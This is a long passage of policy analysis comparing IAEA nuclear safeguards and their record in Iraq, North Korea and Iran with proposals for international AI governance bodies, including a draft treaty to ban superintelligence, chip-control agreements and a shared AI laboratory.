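Suppose the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 kg. The agency usually accepts at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, so it would raise the alarm only if more than about 16.4 kg appeared to be missing. A thief who took 8 kg would set off the alarm only about 20% of the time. To catch that theft 90% of the time, the agency would have to cut the standard deviation to about 2.7 kg. In the safeguards textbook *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that even the best measurements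 at a very large plant may leave enough uncertainty to hide a significant quantity.

Cameras and seals help fill this gap. A seal should show whether someone has opened a container since the last visit, though it cannot keep anyone out. If the seal is intact, inspectors have what they call "continuity of knowledge" and can rely on their earlier measurement. Cameras cover the routes by which material could leave. A cheat might put a photograph of the empty room in front of the lens, so the agency can install two cameras with different focal lengths, since one photograph cannot fool both.

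Visiting inspectors check a random sample of items. They weigh a can, measure its radiation and may send some of its contents to a laboratory, because a can of the right weight might hold lead shot. If the factory stores 400 kg in 200 equal cans and somebody has emptied four of them, inspectors need to check 87 cans for a 90% chance of checking at least one of the four. For a 20% chance, they need only 11. The agency uses both levels, depending on how important the check is. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which pick up microscopic particles that can reveal undeclared nuclear work.

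The agency treats a broken seal, a locked door or a missing significant quantity of nuclear material as an anomaly and asks the state to explain it. If the state cannot explain it satisfactorily and the inspectors conclude that the state has broken its agreement, they report to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's Board of Governors. The Board's 35 member states decide most questions by simple majority, and none has a veto.

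If the Board agrees with the inspectors, it calls on the state to correct the violation and reports the state to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off the agency's help and ask for the return of material the agency supplied, and the agency's members can suspend the state's privileges. None of this would hurt a government that already has the plants it needs. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that the agency has no authority to intervene directly. Individual states can impose their own sanctions, but only the Security Council can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and each of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto its decisions.

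### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and let inspectors check the fuel of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They reported nothing wrong. In undeclared buildings on the same site, scientists were working on enriching uranium for a bomb. The Heritage Foundation points out that Iraq received relatively few inspections, because the schedule depended on a country's nuclear plants and took no account of its government's ambitions.

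The programme came to light only after Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the Gulf War of 1991. The Security Council then gave inspectors far greater powers than they have anywhere else. The first team left for Baghdad on 14 May 1991 and found Tuwaitha in ruins, according to the IAEA's account of the mission. The reactor fuel was still there, but Iraqi officials later admitted they had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from it.

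Iraq resisted inspection even after its defeat. Officials stripped enrichment equipment from two sites and kept inspectors out of the places where they had hidden it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Iraq issued a fuller declaration on 7 July 1991, but went on lying about the centre where it had meant to develop and build nuclear weapons. An agency statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute says that inspectors had dismantled the programme by December 1998, when they withdrew ahead of American and British bombing. In March 2003, two weeks before the United States and its allies invaded, the agency's head told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived it.

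The agency's failure before 1991 showed that its inspectors, who had concentrated on whether a state's declaration was correct, had few means of checking whether it was complete. In 1993 the agency began a reform that led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that states can choose to sign. A state that signs must report on its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors may visit many more places, normally with a day's notice, or as little as two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting.

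The IAEA later argued that with these powers it would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. That is plausible for buildings a short walk from the inspected reactors, but a remote site that nobody had mentioned would have been harder to find. By about 2020, according to an American Nuclear Society page, 136 states had a protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements, but states can still decline to sign, including those that worry their neighbours most.

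### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six bombs in secret, took them apart and joined the treaty in July 1991 without mentioning them. President F. W. de Klerk revealed their existence in March 1993. The agency then had to find out whether South Africa had kept any bomb material. Inspectors compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium on hand, interviewed staff and watched workers disable the shafts dug for a nuclear test. They found no sign that anything was missing.

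The agency's inspections in South Africa succeeded because the government wanted them to. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops had left Angola, and the white leadership was about to hand over power. The agency gave other countries a reason to believe that South Africa had disarmed, but it did not persuade South Africa to do so.

North Korea let inspectors in from 1992 and declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Plutonium produces americium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two in a sample shows when the plutonium was last purified. The inspectors' samples indicated several separations, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. Rosenthal and colleagues cite this as a case in which the agency itself detected an incomplete declaration.

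The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, but China opposed sanctions and the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the known reactor and kept North Korea in the treaty until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, more than thirteen years after the Board's report.

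### Iran

An exiled opposition group revealed secret Iranian nuclear sites in 2002. Inspectors followed up, and in 2004 their samples showed traces of enriched uranium that cast doubt on what Iran had told them. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. In a deal negotiated in 2015, Iran accepted strict limits on its enrichment and unusually thorough inspections, and other countries lifted sanctions in return. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, says Iran's breakout time under the deal was about a year.

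The deal also kept permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block the return of sanctions. If any of the main parties accused Iran of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision.

The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% normally used in weapons. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined the attack. Britain, France and Germany later used the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, but Russia and China refused to recognise the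 restored sanctions.

The strikes wrecked the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running and ended inspection of its uranium enriched up to 60%. Iran had 440.9 kg of this uranium, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said it could be enough for ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not verified it for 17 months. Iran had also declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, just before the war. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the strikes began, and they still do not know its exact location.

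The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader. The strikes hit nuclear facilities, among other places, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the three months before the Board's November meeting. At that meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspection.

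Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow but cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, calls normal inspections under attack "materially impracticable". Grossi told the Security Council in October that access is a legal obligation. He is right about the law, but Iran has a practical reason to refuse. If it tells inspectors where the uranium is and the information leaks, its enemies will know where to bomb.

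The agency's findings were good enough for most of this history. Brundage observes that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet Iran was bombed anyway. He thinks the crisis might not have happened if the 2015 deal had survived. It is hard to be sure, because many of the deal's limits were due to expire within 10 to 15 years, but Iran was furthest from a bomb when inspectors saw the most. Since the attacks, Iran has been much less able to enrich uranium, but the rest of the world has also known far less about its existing stockpile.

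### How much credit the agency deserves

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, Argentina and Libya all stopped programmes that could have led to a bomb. Rosenthal and colleagues add that nobody has detected or reported any meaningful diversion of declared material under the treaty's safeguards.

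Much of this might have happened without the agency. South Korea and Taiwan stopped largely because the United States, which protected them, insisted. Sweden had turned away from the bomb before the treaty came into force. In 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya gave up a programme that the agency had not discovered. Countries that did not want a bomb also had little reason not to sign the treaty, while India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out. A low rate of cheating among members is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards restrained many of them. In its own glossary, the agency calls the safeguards' deterrent effect "essentially non-quantifiable".

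The clean record at declared plants is also hard to interpret, because it would look the same whether safeguards deterred everyone or some thefts went unnoticed. Rosenthal and colleagues compare inspection to a game in which the agency is at some disadvantage, because the state knows roughly what inspectors will check and has access to its own plant every day.

The behaviour of states that cheated is better evidence of what safeguards achieve. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all built secret facilities, when in principle they could have misused declared ones. This suggests they expected inspectors to catch them at the declared sites. Secret facilities take time and money to build, and foreign intelligence services may discover any of them. Safeguards have therefore probably made bombs slower and more expensive to build, even for governments determined to have them.

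Inspections have also reassured countries that were willing to forgo nuclear weapons if their neighbours did. Brazil and Argentina each had a military nuclear programme and distrusted the other. In 1991 they set up a joint body to inspect each other's plants, and the agency inspects both countries too.

### Who the bargain serves

Campbell Craig, whose case for a world state appears above, has a more basic objection. In *The Nonproliferation Complex*, Craig and Ruzicka (2013) call nonproliferation and disarmament an "almost unchallenged objective". They argue that a network of government offices, think tanks, university programmes and foundations has grown up around this objective and makes it look more impartial than it is. In their view, the network serves the existing nuclear powers, above all the United States, by helping to keep the bomb from other states and making pressure on those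 states look respectable, while the nuclear powers put off their own disarmament indefinitely.

The record since 1968 supports much of this. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers has agreed to disarm completely, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Governments deciding whether to trust the treaty also know that outside powers have attacked Iraq, Libya and Iran, none of which had a bomb, and have not attacked North Korea since it built one.

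The criticism is less convincing as a reason to abandon the regime. If thirty states had nuclear weapons, disarmament would probably be harder to negotiate and war more likely. The agency has not always served American policy, either. In 2003, its findings contradicted the American case for invading Iraq.

The same grievances surfaced at the treaty's review conference in New York in April and May 2026, where members tried to agree on how well the treaty was working. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats from 130 states argued for four weeks without reaching a consensus. One important obstacle was a sentence in the draft declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected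 facilities.

The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also failed, over the Middle East and Ukraine respectively. The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes more narrowly that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. The failure did not change anyone's obligations, since the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995 and the inspections do not depend on the conferences. Withdrawals from the treaty would do more damage, and so far only North Korea has announced one.

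## Proposals for an international AI agency

In 2023, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency oversee the most advanced AI. The UN Secretary-General and the Pope made similar appeals that year. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, complains that nobody offered a substantive plan at the time. Several people have since tried to supply one, with designs ranging from a panel of scientists to a single laboratory with the exclusive right to build the most powerful models.

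Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed the proposals and sorted them into seven models. The Legal Priorities Project's *International AI institutions*, which announced the review, lists the models by purpose:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
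- stabilisation and emergency response
- international joint research
- distributing benefits and access

In practice, these purposes require four kinds of work. Scientific consensus requires a body that assesses evidence, while norms and coordinated policy require one that sets standards and perhaps certifies who meets them. Restrictions and emergency response require inspectors and some way to stop violators. Joint research can expand until the international body owns the most advanced development. Proposers mostly add benefit sharing to the other designs as a reward, to give states a reason to join.

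### Assessing evidence and setting standards

*Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023) introduced a 2023 white paper that proposes a separate body for each of several jobs. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI would build a scientific consensus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Trager, 2024) describes the other three bodies. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to the best models, and an AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together to study safety.

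Only the monitoring role, which the white paper treats as a possibility, would put any pressure on a government. In 2024, the French National AI Commission went a little further by calling for a World AI Organization to define binding standards for AI systems and their audits.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a platform inside the United Nations with a mandate from the General Assembly. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work, and many contributors came from Chinese companies and institutes. The platform would begin by coordinating existing UN bodies and setting standards. International conventions could gradually give its members duties that it would oversee. In an emergency, countries might act together to suspend risky experiments, halt the use of a model or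 freeze financial flows. The proposal is based on sovereign equality, so the platform would remain an agency even in its most ambitious form. China has separately proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Also in 2023, Robert Trager and several co-authors suggested a different way to enforce standards. Their International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions. It would check whether each government supervised its AI companies properly, but would not supervise the companies itself. States could then refuse to import products that depend on AI from an uncertified country, or refuse to sell that country specialised chips. Belfield compares the plan to the bodies that set standards for civil aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering. Foreign banks, for example, become reluctant to deal with a country that has poor controls on money laundering.

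Certification is easier for governments to accept because it does not send foreign inspectors into private laboratories. It should work well when a government wants to control its companies but lacks the expertise, or fears that stricter rules will drive them abroad. It is much weaker when the government itself is behind the dangerous project, because the certifier relies on that same government to enforce the rules.

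### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has written an unusually detailed design for an agency with inspection and enforcement powers. The agency would aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which the institute thinks could take decades.

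The design exists in two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create an International Superintelligence Agency. It accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and appears on the book's website. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the numerical limits but replaces the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China. This paper was published again in July 2026, in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI.

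The International Superintelligence Agency would have three organs. The Conference of the Parties, in which every member state has one vote, decides overall policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the fifteen members of the Executive Council. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Technical Secretariat tracks chips and monitors research day to day. The Executive Council appoints the Secretariat's Director-General for a four-year term.

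No Council member has a veto. A simple majority can order an inspection of a suspected site or decide that a state has broken the treaty. A two-thirds majority is needed to appoint or dismiss the Director-General or to exempt an activity, such as medical AI, from the limits. If a delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can tighten a threshold alone, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

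The five permanent members of the Security Council would therefore give up their veto on AI matters. Baruch asked for the same concession on atomic energy in 1946 and did not get it. Scher and colleagues no longer ask for it. Their Executive Council initially has only two members, the United States and China, which must agree on every decision. Either can also block the decisions of a Coalition Technical Body that takes over the Secretariat's work. They reason that these two countries lead in AI and that no agreement could succeed without both.

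This is more realistic, but it means that either power could block an inspection of its own territory or a ruling against itself. To compensate, each would use its own intelligence services to verify compliance and would receive everything the technical body learns. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present and give written approval before a training run large enough to need permission could begin anywhere in the world. Other members would have little say, and the two leading powers could amend the agreement without them, whereas under the earlier draft any member can block an amendment.

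### Limits on training and chips

Both versions limit training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and the number of powerful chips that anyone may keep together without supervision. The chip limit uses the H100 as its unit, a chip that the American company Nvidia designed for AI and that can do about 10^15 operations a second.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule above the threshold |
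|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^22 operations | The state must report the run beforehand, and inspectors may monitor it |
| Training a new model | 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together or networked | The capacity of 16 H100s | The chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

Training runs below 10^22 operations do not need permission. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its training code and an estimate of the total compute, and let officials examine its data. Under the agency draft, the run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. Scher and colleagues dropped this rule and added a list of approved techniques, so that a developer cannot use a permitted run to try out a new method.

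The ban on training with more than 10^24 operations is strict. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much through further training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training the model.

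The chip threshold follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore do a little unreported training but would find a banned run impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists.

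States would have 120 days to find every larger cluster of chips and bring it under monitoring. They would then update a register of the chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified that it had been destroyed. Private companies could still own their data centres, though a company with a small cluster might have to move its chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

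Inspectors would start monitoring new chips at the factory. A factory whose output they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues would also let the Executive Council cap annual production, because a country with a large stock of chips could build superintelligence sooner after leaving the agreement. In data centres, inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity consumption or rerun a sample of the declared work. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

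### Restrictions on research

Limits on compute would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a model that once took 10^24 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^21. Anyone with sixteen H100s could then train it in three days without telling the authorities.

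Both versions therefore restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips. They also restrict methods of training AI across many scattered computers, which would help people evade the chip rules. The agency would ban the most dangerous research and monitor the rest. States could not fund, teach or publish anything on the banned list.

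The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, which would cover much harmless work. Scher and colleagues narrow the restriction to research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, and they explicitly allow work on specific applications such as drug discovery.

To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The institute estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Whistleblowers could report violations to the agency and claim asylum abroad. The consultants of 1946 cited the need to track scientists in this way as one reason inspection without ownership would fail, but the institute considers it an acceptable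 drawback.

### States that stay out or leave

Members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a country outside the treaty. They could also spy on it. If they found credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, these would be a last resort after sanctions and diplomacy. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, avoid harming civilians where practical, and stop once the danger was over. It could not annex territory or overthrow the government. Other members would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, and the Executive Council would review it afterwards.

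The same measures apply to members that cheat. Both versions assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An unauthorised training run would be a "red light", as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan.

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a state may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The wording closely follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires only three months' notice. The more important difference is that the departing state must first send its chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or permanently disable them. If it later tries to build superintelligence, members may still attack it. Scher and colleagues had North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind, and they mention a stricter option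 in which the United States and China could each switch off the other's chips remotely.

Formally, either version would create an international agency, since states join by treaty and can leave. But the members claim a right to stop any state from building what the treaty forbids, including states that leave or never join. The treaty therefore comes close to creating a world-level institution for this one technology. It falls short because the agency has no forces of its own and a state that never signed has accepted no duty to obey. The later version also leaves two large gaps in the agency's authority, since the United States and China can each block a ruling against themselves.

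### What the authors concede

The institute says that the people who wrote its drafts are not policymakers and do not know international law well, and it describes its numerical thresholds as guesses that need more study. It expects intelligence services to find data centres with 10,000 H100s fairly easily, is unsure about those with 1,000, and thinks clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Its own threshold is 16, well below 100.

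Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a halt would sacrifice useful advances, hurt the industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. In 2025 they judged the design technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once, but said that governments lacked the political will and that delay would make the design less effective. The design mostly controls training, because in August 2025 it was not clear that running existing models could speed up AI research much. If it could, governments would need more intrusive controls on how people use models. AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so an agreement signed today would probably need such controls from the start.

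### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield finished a rival plan in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. It has nearly the opposite aim, to help frontier AI development continue safely. The four institutions it proposes would grow out of existing ones over years or decades.

The plan begins with national regulation. Companies would assess the risks before a very large training run, protect their models from theft, report how they use their data centres, and let outsiders test a model before release. A regulator might eventually refuse permission to train or release a model. When Belfield wrote, the usual threshold for such scrutiny was 10^26 operations, which is a hundred times the level at which the institute's treaty would ban training.

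An International AI Agency would align national rules and check that governments applied them. Like the IAEA, it would promote the technology and share its benefits. Belfield expects it to start with light duties, such as comparing companies' promises with what they published, and to inspect data centres only much later. He notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency was founded.

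A Secure Chips Agreement would penalize noncompliance. Its members would sell large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the International AI Agency had found compliant, much as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the production of these chips, so a few governments could make the rule effective. They could begin with a registry based on reports from just six companies. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country could not escape the rule for long by stockpiling them.

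This penalty is far less dangerous than an air strike, and governments could apply it in small steps. Its main weakness is that it only works on countries that need to import chips. The United States designs most of the best chips, so its allies could hardly cut it off, and China is building its own industry. The two leading AI powers are therefore the least exposed to the penalty. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. In that case, it could prevent a careless company from moving to a country with lax rules, but it would do little about a race between the United States and China.

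Belfield concedes that the plan depends on the best models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. If better algorithms or training spread across many sites made them much cheaper to train, the argument for controlling chips would be weaker. The institute's treaty depends on the same assumption, so it restricts research, which Belfield's plan does not do.

In 2021, before most of these proposals, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman suggested an agency modelled on the IAEA. He expected states to do most of the regulating, while the agency coordinated them and upheld a few global "red lines". In July 2026, he and Hall called for an international AI agency. Hatz cites Chesterman's earlier work for two objections to the nuclear comparison, that software is harder to monitor than uranium and that governments have not had a shared shock like Hiroshima. Many of the writers Hatz reviews conclude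 that no existing institution is worth copying whole, and prefer to combine features of several.

### A CERN for AI

Belfield's fourth institution, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, would develop AI itself. Particle accelerators became too expensive for single universities and then for small countries, so European governments built them together. Training frontier models may become too expensive in the same way. In 2024 Belfield estimated that a large training run cost between $10 million and $100 million, and expected the cost to reach tens of billions within a decade. The computers needed for a run would cost about ten times more than the run itself.

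Proposals for an international AI laboratory differ in their aims. A laboratory might study only safety, as the AI Safety Project in the 2023 white paper would, build AI for public purposes such as medicine, or try to build the world's most advanced models. Belfield has the last aim in mind, so he rejects the comparison with CERN, which can safely include rivals because little of its work has military value. He considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

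Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies. Allies would share the cost and contribute chips, researchers and electricity. He models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led and in which allies received technology and contracts according to what they paid. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

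Belfield ranks this partnership against purely private and purely national projects. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security against theft, and last for feasibility. He also ranks it the least adversarial, which is hard to accept from China's point of view. China's leaders would see every major Western power pooling its resources to build the most powerful AI first, while denying China the chips to compete. The partnership would openly preserve the American lead, as Moscow suspected the Baruch Plan would. Belfield lists agreements with adversaries as a final phase, but by then the partnership might have little reason to offer them much.

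A joint AI laboratory would control the technology only if other projects stopped. CERN never stopped anyone else from building an accelerator. If several governments built an AI laboratory and left their competitors free to continue, they would add one more competitor to the race, though perhaps a more careful one.

### One laboratory and a ban elsewhere

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across all intellectual work. The member states would impose a moratorium on all other advanced AI development, run the consortium's laboratory under high security and share what it produced. Companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks.

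Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) explicitly revived the Acheson–Lilienthal proposal of 1946, while acknowledging how much sovereignty it would take from states. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for eventually lifting the ban they propose, so a treaty prohibiting superintelligence could later lead to an international body building it.

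Like the Atomic Development Authority, the consortium would have a monopoly on the dangerous activity and leave safer uses to everyone else. It would also share two of the Authority's advantages: its own experts would know what a violator might try, and any large training run elsewhere would be a clear violation.

The Authority and a single AI laboratory differ most in what would happen if a government seized the facilities. The Authority's plants were to be spread across many countries, but the laboratory would be in one. If the host country seized it, that country would have the world's only advanced AI and the staff who built it, and every other country would have closed its own projects. Building laboratories in several countries would restore the balance between them but give spies more places to break into.

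Theft is also a more serious problem for AI than for nuclear material. A thief who copied a trained model could run it on other computers without repeating the training, whereas someone who stole a little plutonium in 1946 would still have needed a plant to make more. Hatz notes that this danger has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls that rely on hardware. The consortium would therefore have to guard its models at least as carefully as it monitored the world's chips.

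The consortium remains an agency, specifically an ownership authority, if its members enforce the moratorium only at home and may leave to start their own projects. However, it would then fail as soon as one capable country stayed outside. If the moratorium binds every country, including those that refuse to join, and none may withdraw from it, the consortium is a world-level institution with authority over a single technology. Its founders could give it that authority without giving it an army if they were willing to enforce its monopoly themselves.

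Hausenloy and his co-authors call the moratorium global but do not work out the rules for enforcing it, so their proposed laboratory might or might not have a real monopoly. The Acheson–Lilienthal report also lacked enforcement rules, and Baruch tried to add them in the form of fixed penalties. Any plan to give a single laboratory a real monopoly will need enforcement rules too.

| Design | Binding force | Membership | Right of exit | Control of computing power |
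|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho, Trager) | None; it reports on evidence | Governments that take part | Yes | None |
| UN platform (World Internet Conference) | Little at first; later, whatever conventions members accept | All UN members | Depends on the conventions | Members might coordinate policy on chips |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Loss of trade for uncertified countries | States that seek certification | Yes, at the cost of trade | Indirect; states may refuse to export chips |
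| International AI Agency with Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | National law, with loss of chip imports as the penalty | Probably American allies at first | Yes, at the cost of advanced chips | Members track advanced chips and withhold them from others |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Only on the partners | The United States, its allies and companies | As the partners agree | The partnership runs the computers for its own models |
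| International Superintelligence Agency (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) | Bans on training and research, with possible force against members and outsiders | Open to all states; no vetoes | After 12 months, without chip clusters or freedom to build superintelligence | Inspectors monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s |
| Coalition led by the United States and China (Scher and colleagues) | The same, but either leader can block a ruling | Open to all states; two hold the power | The same | The same, with possible caps on chip production |
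| CERN for AI without a ban | Only on its members | States that pay for it | Normally yes | The laboratory owns its own computers |
| Single laboratory with a ban elsewhere | A monopoly on advanced AI, which members enforce | Its signatories, though the ban is global | Undecided; without one, it is a world-level institution | The laboratory has all the computing power used to develop advanced AI |

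## The case against both

The designs for an AI agency and the arguments for a world state share the assumption that governments left to themselves will eventually cause a disaster. Some scholars and officials doubt this because they think that fear, law or self-interest already restrains states enough, or that each country can protect itself. If they are right, a powerful international authority would be an unnecessary risk, even if it never became a tyranny.

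### How well states can bear anarchy

Hobbes thought that states could bear anarchy better than individuals can. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest by trickery, with help from others, or while the stronger person sleeps. A large state in Hobbes's time could survive most attacks, and its subjects could keep working behind its frontiers.

Nuclear weapons removed much of this difference. North Korea can probably reach American cities with its missiles, so a poor state can now threaten to devastate the strongest one. Borders would also do little to protect people once a nuclear war began.

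But the fear of retaliation still protects states, as Kavka pointed out. Even a country that has lost its government and its cities can destroy its attacker if a few of its submarines survive. Hobbes's conclusion can therefore hold despite nuclear weapons, though for a reason he never gave, and only while retaliation remains possible.

### Peace through fear of retaliation

Kenneth Waltz, an influential American theorist of international relations, thought that fear of retaliation could keep the peace for good. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz 1981) argued that leaders enter conventional wars by miscalculation because battles are hard to predict. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, although each believed their forces were evenly matched. Waltz thought the damage a few warheads would do to a city was easy to foresee, and that a leader who expected to lose either two cities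 or ten would stop calculating and look for a way out of the conflict.

The threat of retaliation does not have to be very reliable to deter an attack. Suppose an attacker gains G if the victim does not retaliate and loses L if it does. The attacker should expect a net loss once the chance of retaliation exceeds G/(G + L). If the attacker would gain a province worth 1 unit but lose main cities worth 100, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter it.

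For deterrence to work, the victim of a surprise attack must still have weapons left. Waltz called the balance of terror "indestructible". He cited an estimate that the best attack the Soviet Union could launch in the mid-1980s would leave the United States with about 6,400 warheads. About 1,000 submarine warheads could destroy three-quarters of Soviet industrial targets, so the Americans would have had several times what they needed.

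Waltz concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make war rarer, and that the United States had tried too hard to prevent that spread. He opposed a rapid spread because new owners need time to learn caution. The failure of the Baruch Plan did not surprise him, because he thought great powers always counter one another's weapons, usually by copying them. He also did not think the bomb had ended anarchy among states, and in 2000 he still described international politics as "a self-help arena", in which states must provide for their own security.

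He thought disarmament was riskier than deterrence. According to The National Interest's *A TNI Classic*, in 2010 he accepted smaller arsenals but credited nuclear weapons with "sixty-five years of peace" and warned that abolishing them would make another world war possible. This argument applies to abolition but not to every reform. According to Craig, the official policy of the nuclear powers reflects a broader fear that any transformation of the present order is the greatest danger. Both fears count against a world state, which would have to collect every warhead from governments that had not yet decided whether to trust it.

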